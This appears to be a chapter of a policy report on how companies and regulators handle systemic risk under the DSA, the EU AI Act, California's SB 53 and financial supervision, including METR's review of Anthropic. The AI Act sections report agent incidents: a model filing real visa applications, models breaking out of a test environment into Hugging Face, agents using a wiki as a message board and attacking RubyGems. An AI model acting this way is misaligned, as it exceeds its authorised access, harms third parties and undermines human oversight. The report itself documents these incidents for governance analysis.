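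### The yearly cycle for platforms

The DSA's duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In 2025, 23 platforms and two search engines had to be audited, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). They range from Facebook and TikTok to Wikipedia and Booking.com, and all follow the same steps.

1. Under Article 34, the company assesses the systemic risks that come from the design, functioning or use of its service. The law names four areas: illegal content; fundamental rights; civic discourse, elections and public security; and gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's well-being. The company must consider foreseeable harms as well as actual ones, judge how severe and how probable they are, and examine how its recommender, moderation and advertising systems contribute. It does this at least once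 a year, and also before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks.
2. Under Article 35, it takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found, for example by changing how it recommends posts.
3. It pays an independent auditor to check its compliance.
4. It sends the assessment, the measures and the audit report to regulators, and publishes them after removing confidential information.

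The European Board for Digital Services, where national regulators meet, then works with the Commission on an annual overview of the most prominent and recurrent risks. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) adds that the overview is supposed to identify best practices. Each company reports only on its own service, so the Board is the DSA's nearest equivalent to an official who holds all ten employers' AI registers and can compare them.

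### Better structure, much the same content

*Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments*, by ECNL, a civil society group in The Hague, covers the reports from 2023 to 2025 on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. It focuses on fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression. Most of the first reports had no section on these rights, but by the third round every platform's report except YouTube's had one. The reports also became easier to read. But ECNL saw no meaningful improvement in their content, although each is more than 100 pages long.

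In 2025, for example, TikTok rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "Medium" but did not explain which rights were most at risk or how it had reached the rating. X sorts risks into three tiers without giving a threshold for any of them. Facebook's report lists ways in which upload filters can wrongly remove posts, but has no figures on how often this happened. No platform meaningfully assessed what its own profiling and advertising do to users' privacy, although the GDPR already requires companies to analyse risky data processing.

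The clearest gap concerns YouTube's moderation. According to Google's transparency figures, YouTube users filed 483,750 complaints about moderation decisions in the first half of 2025, and the company reversed 247,357 of the decisions, or 51%. TikTok reinstated about 1.3 million items after some 3 million complaints, or 43%, while reporting that its automated moderation was more than 98% accurate. Neither company's risk report discussed why so many complaints succeeded.

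These figures are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem. Suppose a platform removes 10 million posts and 98% of the removals are correct, which leaves 200,000 mistakes. If everyone affected by a mistake appeals, along with 200,000 other people, half of the appeals will succeed. But if only one in ten of the people affected by a mistake appeals, the same 200,000 successful appeals would imply 2 million mistakes and an accuracy of 80%. The platform could estimate its accuracy by re-checking a random sample of its removals, which outsiders can't do, and a risk assessment is the obvious place to report the result.

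X reasoned in the opposite direction. Only 1% of appeals against one of its warning labels succeeded, and X concluded that the label was about 99% accurate. The low success rate could equally mean that X rarely reverses its decisions.

### Blaming bad actors

Two other campaign groups, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), examined what platforms report about elections and public debate. In *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), they compare the reports published in late 2024 with those published a year later, using four benchmarks:

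- whether the platform examines its own design as a cause of harm, including how it ranks posts and pays creators
- whether it treats public debate as something to protect all year round, or mainly as a matter of disinformation at election time
- whether outsiders could check that its measures work, using baseline figures and measurable outcomes
- whether it shows who does the work, with what resources, and whether outside advice changed anything

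The groups rated the newer reports on a five-point scale, from very weak (1) to very strong (5).

| Platform | Own design | Breadth of public debate | Checkable measures | Staff and outside advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Google Search and YouTube | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| LinkedIn | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| TikTok | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| X | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

No platform scored above 3, and the lowest average score, 1.8, was for checkable measures. The groups found that platforms still attribute risks mainly to "bad actors", such as foreign governments that spread disinformation, and treat their ranking systems as neutral tools that others misuse. In its 2024 report, which Watolla quotes, X warned that "bad actors may stay a step ahead".

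The externality argument predicts this emphasis. Spammers and foreign agents harm the platform as well as the public, so the company has its own reasons to study them. Ranking posts by engagement may harm public debate too, but it helps the company sell advertising, so the company has less reason to look for that harm, even when the law requires it to assess both risks.

The reports on Facebook and Instagram were also nearly identical, even though Instagram has younger users and relies more on influencers. It looks as if people filled in a template. But the scores are the groups' own judgements, and the groups did not score the first set of reports in the same way, so we can't tell from the scores whether any platform improved.

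### What the reports and audits add

Most of the critics are campaign groups that want tougher enforcement, and ECNL judged the reports against its own recommendations. The critics also worked from public versions, which may lack data that the Commission receives. A fair assessment has to compare the reports with what existed before the DSA, when large platforms published nothing comparable.

*Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act*, from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, an academic research centre, calls the first round of assessments an important step towards transparency. YouTube, for instance, publicly considered how its features could contribute to behavioural addiction in children. Scott (2025) points out in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* that X acknowledged some users censor themselves after abuse and harassment. Facebook's 2024 report rated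 its risk from child sexual abuse material at tier 5 before countermeasures and tier 2 after them.

Yet the Institute also concludes that the first round provided no new information about the risks or about whether the countermeasures work. Its best example is TikTok's tool for limiting daily screen time. TikTok's first assessment presented the tool as a way to protect minors, but neither the assessment nor the audit evaluated whether it was effective. Documents from a US lawsuit show that TikTok's own teams expected such tools to have little effect. Their conclusion did not reach the public report, so a weak report isn't proof that a company has paid no attention to a risk.

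The platforms pay the auditors, who are therefore less likely than campaigners to favour harsh verdicts. KPMG, itself an accounting firm, compiled the auditors' opinions for the 2024/2025 audit year.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider how the service's own systems influence them (34(2)) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
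| Keep the supporting documents (34(3)) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Reduce the risks (35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

The platforms did far better at documenting their risk assessments than at carrying them out. The auditors' comments could widen this gap, because many called for more formal documentation. Auditors also reached no conclusion on several social media platforms because the Commission was already investigating them, so the audits provided the least information where regulators had the most reason for concern.

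Some overall audit results are hard to connect with harm to society. Stripchat, an adult webcam site, was the only service with a fully positive opinion. Wikipedia had the highest share of negative opinions, after having none the year before. X's auditor gave it no negative opinion on any individual duty, and its report tied for the highest total in the Liberties and EPD ratings. Yet in December 2025 the Commission fined X over an advertising archive that lacked essential data and was hard to access. Auditors used different methods, so differences in strictness may explain part of this.

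### Where nobody adds up the risks

In its first overview, in 2025, the Board summarised what companies and outside groups had written. It did not compare the companies, though it could have, and it explicitly declined to judge whether any of them were complying. Scott notes that regulators still depended on companies to flag problems. He also reads the overview as partly a political response to American accusations that the DSA amounts to censorship.

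The Board would have struggled to add up the results even if it had tried. Watolla found that Google uses no severity scale, while Snapchat uses three levels, Pinterest four, and LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X five. A "medium" risk at one company may be "low" at another. This is the same problem as registers that name a product in different ways, except that here the regulators already hold all the documents.

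The platforms also mostly kept to the four areas in the law, although Meta, for example, added a category for deceptive and misleading behaviour. The Board organised its own chapter on risks under the same four headings, in the same order. People who saw the shortened fault trees also tended to stay within the headings they were given, although the DSA's headings are so broad that a company could fit most harms under one of them.

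Enforcement has gone further than the overview. According to KPMG, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information under the DSA by January 2026, most often about systemic risk assessment. Fifteen led to investigations. Three of those had ended, two with binding commitments and one with the fine on X. According to ECNL, the investigation of TikTok exposed gaps in the methods and evidence behind risk assessments. A platform that submits a vague report therefore runs some risk of detailed questions, though by January 2026 the Commission had not fined anyone for a poor assessment.

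### Four fixed risks and a search for others

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, but can argue that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk. Carey criticises this classification because it has only two categories, systemic risk or none, whereas the Act's other rules are supposed to be proportionate to the risk.

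Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. Developers must also secure the models against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act leaves the details to a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show compliance in another way.

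The Code's safety and security chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

For each of these risks, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, defines tiers of risk in advance, tests the model, and decides before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It then sends the AI Office a report on the model. The public gets only summaries, and only when they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, so outsiders can't review these reports as they have reviewed the platforms' reports.

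The developer must also search for other systemic risks. It starts from the broad types of harm in the Act's definition, then considers what its model can do, how people use it and what has gone wrong with similar models. If it finds a risk that meets the definition, it must treat that risk the same way as the four on the list.

This is a stronger remedy for omissions than a box marked "other risks", because the developer must carry out and document a search. But the developer decides which risks the search has identified. The Code's four risks don't include concentration of power or competitive racing between developers, which experts ranked among the five most severe AI risks in the study of 200 companies. They don't include the shared hiring tool either. If ten employers' tools all relied on one general-purpose model, the harm would come more from the model's popularity than from its advanced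 capabilities, and a developer could leave it out in good faith.

There is some evidence that requiring companies to assess a specific risk draws their attention to it. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks tracked under its safety framework. Three months later, the Code made harmful manipulation one of its four risks, so OpenAI, as a signatory, now has to assess manipulation regardless of what its own framework covers. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September, though Google may have planned the addition anyway.

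### What developers disclosed and what the AI Office asked

Developers have published safety frameworks and reports on individual models for several years. The most specific disclosures of 2026 concern unintended actions by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic revealed in October. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Anthropic itself reported this to the government.

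Earlier cases had been more serious. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. It can demand documents, test models, order changes, and restrict or recall a model. Fines go up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can also fine a developer for an incomplete or misleading answer. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

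On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall") reports that the requests went to more than 30 developers, mainly those not yet in informal contact with the Office. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its agents used a wiki in Graz as a message board. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that such reports "are not just a tick-box".

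OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, in which its agents attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* ("OpenAI did not report a security incident") notes that the Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

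In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the cyberattacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) ("AI attacks"). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The Act exempts much of the research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers disagree about its reach, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog summary of the Euronews report, adds that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

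The Commission followed up in November with more detailed questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month.

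The new regulator has started fast, but it relies heavily on what companies choose to tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which researchers and campaign groups point out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims such as test results. Fischer and Presta (2026) likewise observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such a breakout.

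### California's narrower law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It covers catastrophic risk, meaning that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition is easier to apply than the EU's but leaves out more. It excludes harm that builds up gradually across society, as well as many real breakouts. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, reports that Californian officials judged the Hugging Face incident below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. It adds that EU rules don't require an independent investigation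 either, and that the public learned of the recent incidents from outside researchers, company disclosures, the victims and government testers.

| | DSA | AI Act, most capable models | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that companies must examine | Four broad areas | Four risks in the Code, plus a search for others | Catastrophic risks only |
| Compulsory yearly audit | Yes | No, but the AI Office can test models | No |
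| What the public sees | Assessments, measures and audits, without confidential parts | Summaries, where necessary | Safety frameworks and model reports |
| Largest fine | 6% of global turnover | 3% of global turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation |

### Attention and form-filling together

The DSA has led companies to give systemic risk at least some organisational attention. It requires each large platform to have an independent compliance function, and auditors gave 88% to 96% of services a fully positive opinion on theirs, depending on the requirement. KPMG also found that the 2025 reports concentrated on protecting minors and on AI. The Commission had issued guidelines on minors that July and was investigating several platforms over their protection. Companies seem to focus on the regulator's priorities, although public concern about children online could have had the same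 effect.

The parts that improved most are the ones an outsider can check quickly, such as headings, records and the layout of the report. That fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which effort shifts toward what is measured. Much of the rest resembles the symbolic compliance that Waldman found in privacy work. Publication may even make candour less likely, because a platform that admits its ranking system harms teenagers creates evidence that could be used against it in court. Coglianese and Lazer expected companies to avoid recording hazards for a similar reason.

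None of the reviews measured staff time, but the evidence suggests that the duty gets companies to assign people to systemic risk and to put something in writing. Where nobody follows up, the writing tends to become form-filling. A developer can describe its risk process at length without revealing much, so specific questions, such as how many incidents it has had, work better.

Regulators could ask OpenAI and Anthropic such questions because the agents had broken into somebody's computers. Regulators have no such event to ask about when ten employers reject the same applicants, or when workers gradually stop questioning a machine.

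## Governance designs that keep both compliance and systemic risk in view

Most systemic risks produce no incident that would prompt a regulator to ask questions, so someone has to make sure those questions get asked anyway. Companies, regulators and researchers have tried or proposed several ways to do this, and a hypothetical lender helps show what each would change.

### A lender with 1,000 governance hours

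Suppose a medium-sized European lender spends 1,000 staff hours a year on AI governance. Its most important AI system is a credit-scoring model bought from a vendor. Credit scoring is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the lender will have duties as a deployer from December 2027, and it already works as if they applied.

| Work | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Register of AI systems and supplier paperwork | 180 |
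| Data protection impact assessment, plus the AI Act's assessment of effects on fundamental rights | 220 |
| Testing the credit model on the lender's own applicants | 200 |
| Logs, human oversight and staff training | 160 |
| Policies, audits and board papers | 200 |
| Risks beyond the lender itself | 40 |

This is a diligent lender, and an auditor could reconstruct any refusal from its records. But nobody could use those records to answer the following questions:

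- How many rival lenders use the same model, or other products trained on the same credit data?
- When the model wrongly refuses someone, how many other lenders refuse the same person?
- If the vendor changes the model, does lending shift across the whole market in the same week?
- Does the vendor depend on a cloud company or general-purpose model that competing vendors also use?
- What would the other lenders do if the model failed for all of them on the same day?

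Suppose eight of the region's ten lenders use the model, and each plans to hire 20 temporary underwriters, people who judge loan applications by hand, if the model stops working. Someone who read a single plan would approve it. But if all eight lenders call the same staffing agency, and it has 60 underwriters, 100 of the 160 positions would stay empty.

### A separate owner, budget and place on the board's agenda

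Staff drift towards work that somebody checks, and board agendas fill up with items that have deadlines. A company can resist both pressures by reserving time for systemic risk. The lender could give one analyst a flat salary, 100 protected hours and a standing item on the agenda of the board's risk committee, ahead of the compliance papers. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly advise separating easily measured tasks from the rest.

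In the allocation model, reserving a modest number of hours for systemic risk only slightly lowers the total value of the team's work. If the lender freely chose its split of 960 compliance hours and 40 systemic-risk hours, it must weigh compliance about 4.9 times as heavily as systemic risk (the square root of 960/40). By those weights, moving from 40 systemic-risk hours to 100 lowers total value by only 0.7%, while raising what the team achieves on systemic risk by 58%. The loss is small because the last hours of compliance work were adding little. Reserving half of all the hours would lower total value by about 17%, so the argument supports only a modest reserve. It also fails if the law leaves no compliance hours to spare, in which case the lender has to pay for 60 more hours.

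The nearest evidence that such a post matters comes from banks. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, found that US banks whose risk managers had more independence and standing before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and less extreme losses during it. A cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid reckless loans, so the officer may explain only part of the difference. These were also losses to the banks themselves, which they already had good reason to prevent. Nobody has shown that a similar post makes a company more attentive to harm that falls on others.

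Giving systemic risk a separate owner may not work. Under the DSA, platforms' independent compliance functions satisfied auditors far more often than their systemic risk assessments did. A company can create the post but leave its holder without data, allies or permission to question a profitable product. Colleagues may also stop raising concerns because they see systemic risk as somebody else's job. In a firm where one lawyer handles all AI governance, that lawyer would also own systemic risk, so the roles would not be separate.

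### Fewer checks, and shared ones

Rules accumulate inside companies for reasons that have little to do with whether they work. In *Safety clutter*, Rae, Provan and colleagues (2018) define the term as procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that do nothing for the safety of the actual work. They describe three forms: checks that duplicate each other, rules for dangerous jobs that spread to harmless ones, and procedures with more detail than anyone needs. Clutter lasts because a company will add a check after an accident on slight evidence but wants strong evidence before removing one.

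*Should We Cut the Cards?* (Havinga, Shire and Rae, 2022) tested one such check on a large construction project, where workers filled in a short risk-assessment card before each task. The researchers interviewed and watched workers during periods when the cards were compulsory, optional or banned, and found no evidence for any of the ways the cards were supposed to prevent accidents. Workers who defended the cards tended to think the cards helped other people. The cards did provide a paper trail in case of blame, much like the logs that Waldman's privacy professionals kept. The study covered only one project and examined how the cards might work, not accident rates.

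A company has to be careful about removing checks because they have never found a fault. Suppose three of the lender's managers have signed off a monthly summary of the credit model for five years without finding one. If one summary in twenty contained a fault, the chance of 60 clean months in a row would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5%. The clean record therefore makes frequent faults unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a rare and costly one, or show whether the managers would notice a fault. The lender can test whether they would by planting an error in a summary. If all three sign it, the check is clutter. If one of them catches the error, the lender might keep that manager's sign-off and drop the other two.

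Sharing checks saves more time. The AI Act lets a deployer build its fundamental rights assessment on the data protection impact assessment it has already done, and the vendor could answer one set of technical questions for all its customers. Suppose merging and pruning checks saves the lender 120 hours. Under the allocation model, the team would spend 24 of every 25 freed hours on more compliance work, leaving fewer than five of the 120 for systemic risk. Cutting paperwork therefore does very little for systemic risk unless somebody reserves the freed time for it.

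Sharing an audit also creates a systemic risk. If eight lenders rely on one audit of the credit model, one careless auditor misleads eight boards. A pooled audit can also hide local faults, just as the hiring vendor's respectable overall impact ratio hid positions that failed the test. It might be sensible for lenders to share the facts about how the vendor built the model but test it separately on their own applicants.

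### A fixed core list and an open search

People overlook what a checklist omits, and companies tend to report risks that could cost them money. Both are reasons to add some neglected risks to the checklist, while keeping it short enough that people will still read it.

Saeri and colleagues, who coded the public statements of 200 large companies, propose three tiers of reporting. Every large company would report on a few risks to which companies are broadly exposed, such as AI-enabled cyber threats. Companies would also report on the risks to which experts judge their sector vulnerable, and on those for which their role in the AI supply chain makes them responsible. A large bank that deploys AI would therefore report on cyber threats, on AI-enabled fraud because it is in finance, and on multi-agent risks, which come from AI systems interacting with one another, because it is a deployer.

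These designs borrow their structure from climate reporting. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the usual standard for counting emissions, separates a company's direct emissions from those it causes through its purchases and sales. The international climate disclosure standard refers companies to guidance for their own sector. For AI, the expert survey that the study used as its benchmark provides initial ratings of vulnerability and responsibility.

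The role tier would make the most difference. On a five-point scale, the experts rated deployers' responsibility for multi-agent risks at 4.7, higher than for any other risk. Only 1% of the deployers among the 100 largest companies acknowledged those risks. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study, but self-interest probably doesn't explain the proposal, since it would give banks more to report.

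The three tiers would not lead the lender to the shared credit model, though, because the list of risks behind them has no entry for shared tools, and "multi-agent risks" is only a related category. A fixed list therefore needs an open-ended search for risks beside it, like the one the EU's code of practice requires of developers of the most capable models. The search works better with a prompt that makes the team look beyond the company. For the lender, this might be "name a harm that would happen only if several lenders did what we do", and the team would also name two people outside the company whom it had asked.

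Even so, templates for reporting "nothing found" would soon circulate. The expert ratings will also become outdated. Saeri and colleagues point out that AI changes too quickly for past incidents to reliably predict future harm, and the same is true of past expert opinions.

### Reports that tie each risk to a measure and a result

A long report can describe many good practices without showing whether any risk has fallen. The platforms' risk reports had this fault, and so do corporate statements about AI. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks, but Saeri and colleagues had to abandon a plan to match each measure to the risk it addressed because companies rarely gave enough detail.

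The remedy is to require each checklist entry to name a risk, what the company does about it, and a number that would change if that action failed.

| Risk | Typical entry | Linked entry |
|---|---|---|
| The credit model stops working | "We maintain robust continuity arrangements" | 20 temporary underwriters on call; in the last drill, staff decided 35% of a normal day's applications |
| The model wrongly refuses people | "We are committed to fair lending" | Staff re-check 200 refusals a quarter by hand; they reversed 9 in the last one |
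| Rivals depend on the same vendor | No entry | Vendor asked in March; it supplies "most" lenders in the region; supervisor informed |

UK emissions reporting is the best reason to think that a published number can change behaviour, though carbon emissions are easier to verify than fair lending. Existing standards can also be used for the middle step. Saeri and colleagues mention ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, which requires a company to list every control in the standard and justify in writing each one it includes or leaves out.

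The only international reporting scheme for AI partly combines compliance with attention to systemic risk. The G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, during Japan's presidency, and asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to monitor it. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* is built around the code's 11 actions, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, and its first round in 2025 produced 25 reports. According to Saeri and colleagues, reviewers found the answers too general and inconsistent to compare or verify. The OECD's own analysis, reposted in a chamber of commerce bulletin, EACCNY's *Chapter News*, was more favourable, noting that the larger technology firms had more advanced practices, particularly for assessing risks to society as a whole. Those firms also have the most staff to write reports, so the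 difference may partly reflect better drafting.

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It has structured questions instead of open ones, with different questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. It also covers AI agents and, as Saeri and colleagues explain, includes questions about systemic risks with indicative thresholds. In response to one question, organisations can describe uses of their systems that could pose an intolerable risk.

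Version 2.0 of the reporting form does not require an organisation to say which AI risks it is exposed to or which of its measures addresses which risk, so a company could complete the whole form without naming a risk. Participation is voluntary, and nobody verifies the answers. By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report, ranging from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI to a preparatory school. Google and Anthropic had reported in the first round but were not among them, though they may have joined since.

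Adding the missing link would be a small change to the form, but it would make honest answers riskier, because a claimant could use a published drill failure against the company. Companies also tend to put effort into the numbers they report, so a lender that reports how many refusals its staff reverse may start choosing easy refusals to re-check.

### Exercises and incident reports across companies

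Somebody would have had to compare the eight plans to discover the shortage of underwriters. No improvement to the lender's own report would have revealed it.

The Bank of England has shown how to examine systemic risk in finance. In June 2023 it began a "system-wide exploratory scenario", and published the results in November 2024. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds, asset managers and the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers. The Bank gave them all the same hypothetical shock, in which a sudden rise in geopolitical tension sent bond prices falling for ten days, and asked what each would do. It combined the answers, worked out how the firms' actions would affect one another, and took the results back for a second round.

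The firms' expectations did not match. Many funds planned to raise cash by borrowing against their bonds, but banks were less willing to lend than the funds had assumed. Firms also wanted to sell more sterling corporate bonds than others wanted to buy, which brought that market close to ceasing to function. The market for UK government bonds held up better, partly because the funds behind the pension crisis of 2022 had since built larger buffers. Each fund's plan to borrow had been reasonable by itself, just as each lender's plan to hire underwriters had been.

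The Bank was not grading individual firms, so the firms had less reason to make themselves look good. Their answers were still statements of intent, and a frightened trader may act differently. A single scenario also tests only the chain of events its designers imagined.

AI is an obvious subject for a system-wide exercise. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that the three most common suppliers of AI models made up 44% of all the model suppliers firms named. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the two regulators to run AI-specific stress tests. The Bank's second system-wide exercise, which began in December 2025, is about private equity and private credit.

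In a fairly simple exercise on credit models, the regulator could tell all ten lenders that the vendor had withdrawn the model for ten working days because of a security flaw. Within a day, each lender would write down whom it would call, how many applications it would decide and which applicants it would put at the back of the queue. The regulator would then add up the planned calls to the staffing agency. The exercise might take a lender 30 hours, mostly from people who know the business better than the compliance rules, and it would answer the last of the five questions.

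Supervisors can find a model's other users without running an exercise if companies file comparable registers. Since 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to register their contracts with technology suppliers in a standard format. In November 2025 European supervisors used those registers to name 19 suppliers, including the largest cloud companies, as critical to the sector. They could do this because the law set the format and required supervisors to combine the entries. An official with all ten employers' AI registers could do something similar.

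Incident reports are harder to pool. EU financial firms must tell regulators about major IT incidents, and some repeated incidents with the same root cause count together. Saeri and colleagues point out that such rules will cover AI incidents only when they are also IT or cyber incidents. A lender may have to report that its credit model went down, but the rules don't count it as an incident when a working model wrongly refuses the same people at eight lenders. Apart from developers of the most advanced models, large companies in most countries also have no confidential channel for reporting AI problems that fall outside the existing rules. Saeri and colleagues want such channels alongside public disclosure, since outsiders can compare companies only if the record is public.

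### Outside reviewers with access to the inside

A reviewer who works inside a company for a while can compare its public statements with its internal data and ask about things nobody there thought to write down.

The most thorough example so far comes from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic said in October that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) therefore describes giving evaluators the employee-like access that Amodei had promised and letting them publish reasoned conclusions. Evaluators should have expertise and hold no equity in the company.

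Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the analysis. At 40 hours a week each, the team spent roughly 1,100 hours on essentially one question, how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company, whereas the lender has 1,000 hours a year for everything.

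METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Such a speedup in AI development would have effects far beyond one company, and outsiders could not have estimated it nearly as well from public models alone.

The access also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reporting. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes the company's August risk report, whose public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, adding that this was more likely too high than too low but that a speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have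 told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models was low in mid-July, but thinks the models may already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

An earlier review shows why it helps to examine the evidence separately from the conclusion. In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's February report, which argued that the risk of its models automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low. METR agreed because of evidence that had appeared since, but it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. The report leaned on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and it counted one missing answer as a "no". A checklist that only recorded whether the company had carried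 out a survey would have missed these flaws.

The weakness of the November assessment is that the public cannot see most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted this evidence to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR could also publish its main conclusions and a table of the kinds of evidence it had to withhold. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on its pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise.

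The company's reason is fair. If the redacted pages explain how to speed up research, publishing them could worsen the race that makes the speed-up dangerous. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement. Cotra (2026) works at METR but had objected to this kind of arrangement in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement, because the science of measuring whether people might lose control of AI is too young to have settled methods to audit against.

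Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, even though they removed the analysis of what might slow progress. He wants the US Congress to demand the full version. Giving someone a legal right to read the evidence would solve much of the problem without publishing anything useful to competitors. The EU's AI Office already has the power to demand documents.

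Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The split wouldn't have shown how staff or board members spent their time, but it would have been one of the few direct measurements of how much a developer gives to each kind of work.

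Independence is also hard to maintain. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access. A reviewer who depends on the company's goodwill has a reason to be polite, even if unpaid. The arrangement is also voluntary, as was most risk management for advanced AI when Bengio and colleagues surveyed it early in the year.

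An outside evaluator like METR will not spend eleven weeks at a medium-sized lender. The nearest substitute is an organization that already visits several lenders, such as a bank supervisor or an audit firm. Supervisors can compare what they see across lenders. Auditors owe each client confidentiality and would need permission to mention that seven other clients use the same model.

### What each design needs to be true

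The designs are based on different explanations of why companies neglect systemic risk, and a company that picks the wrong design may waste its money.

| Design | If compliance crowds out attention | If compliance builds capacity | If companies had little to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate owner, budget and board slot | Protects hours that deadlines would take | Gives new staff and data a use beyond the law | Nobody creates the post unless somebody insists |
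| Fewer, shared checks | Frees hours, if the company reserves them | May remove a useful register or test | Saves money and changes little else |
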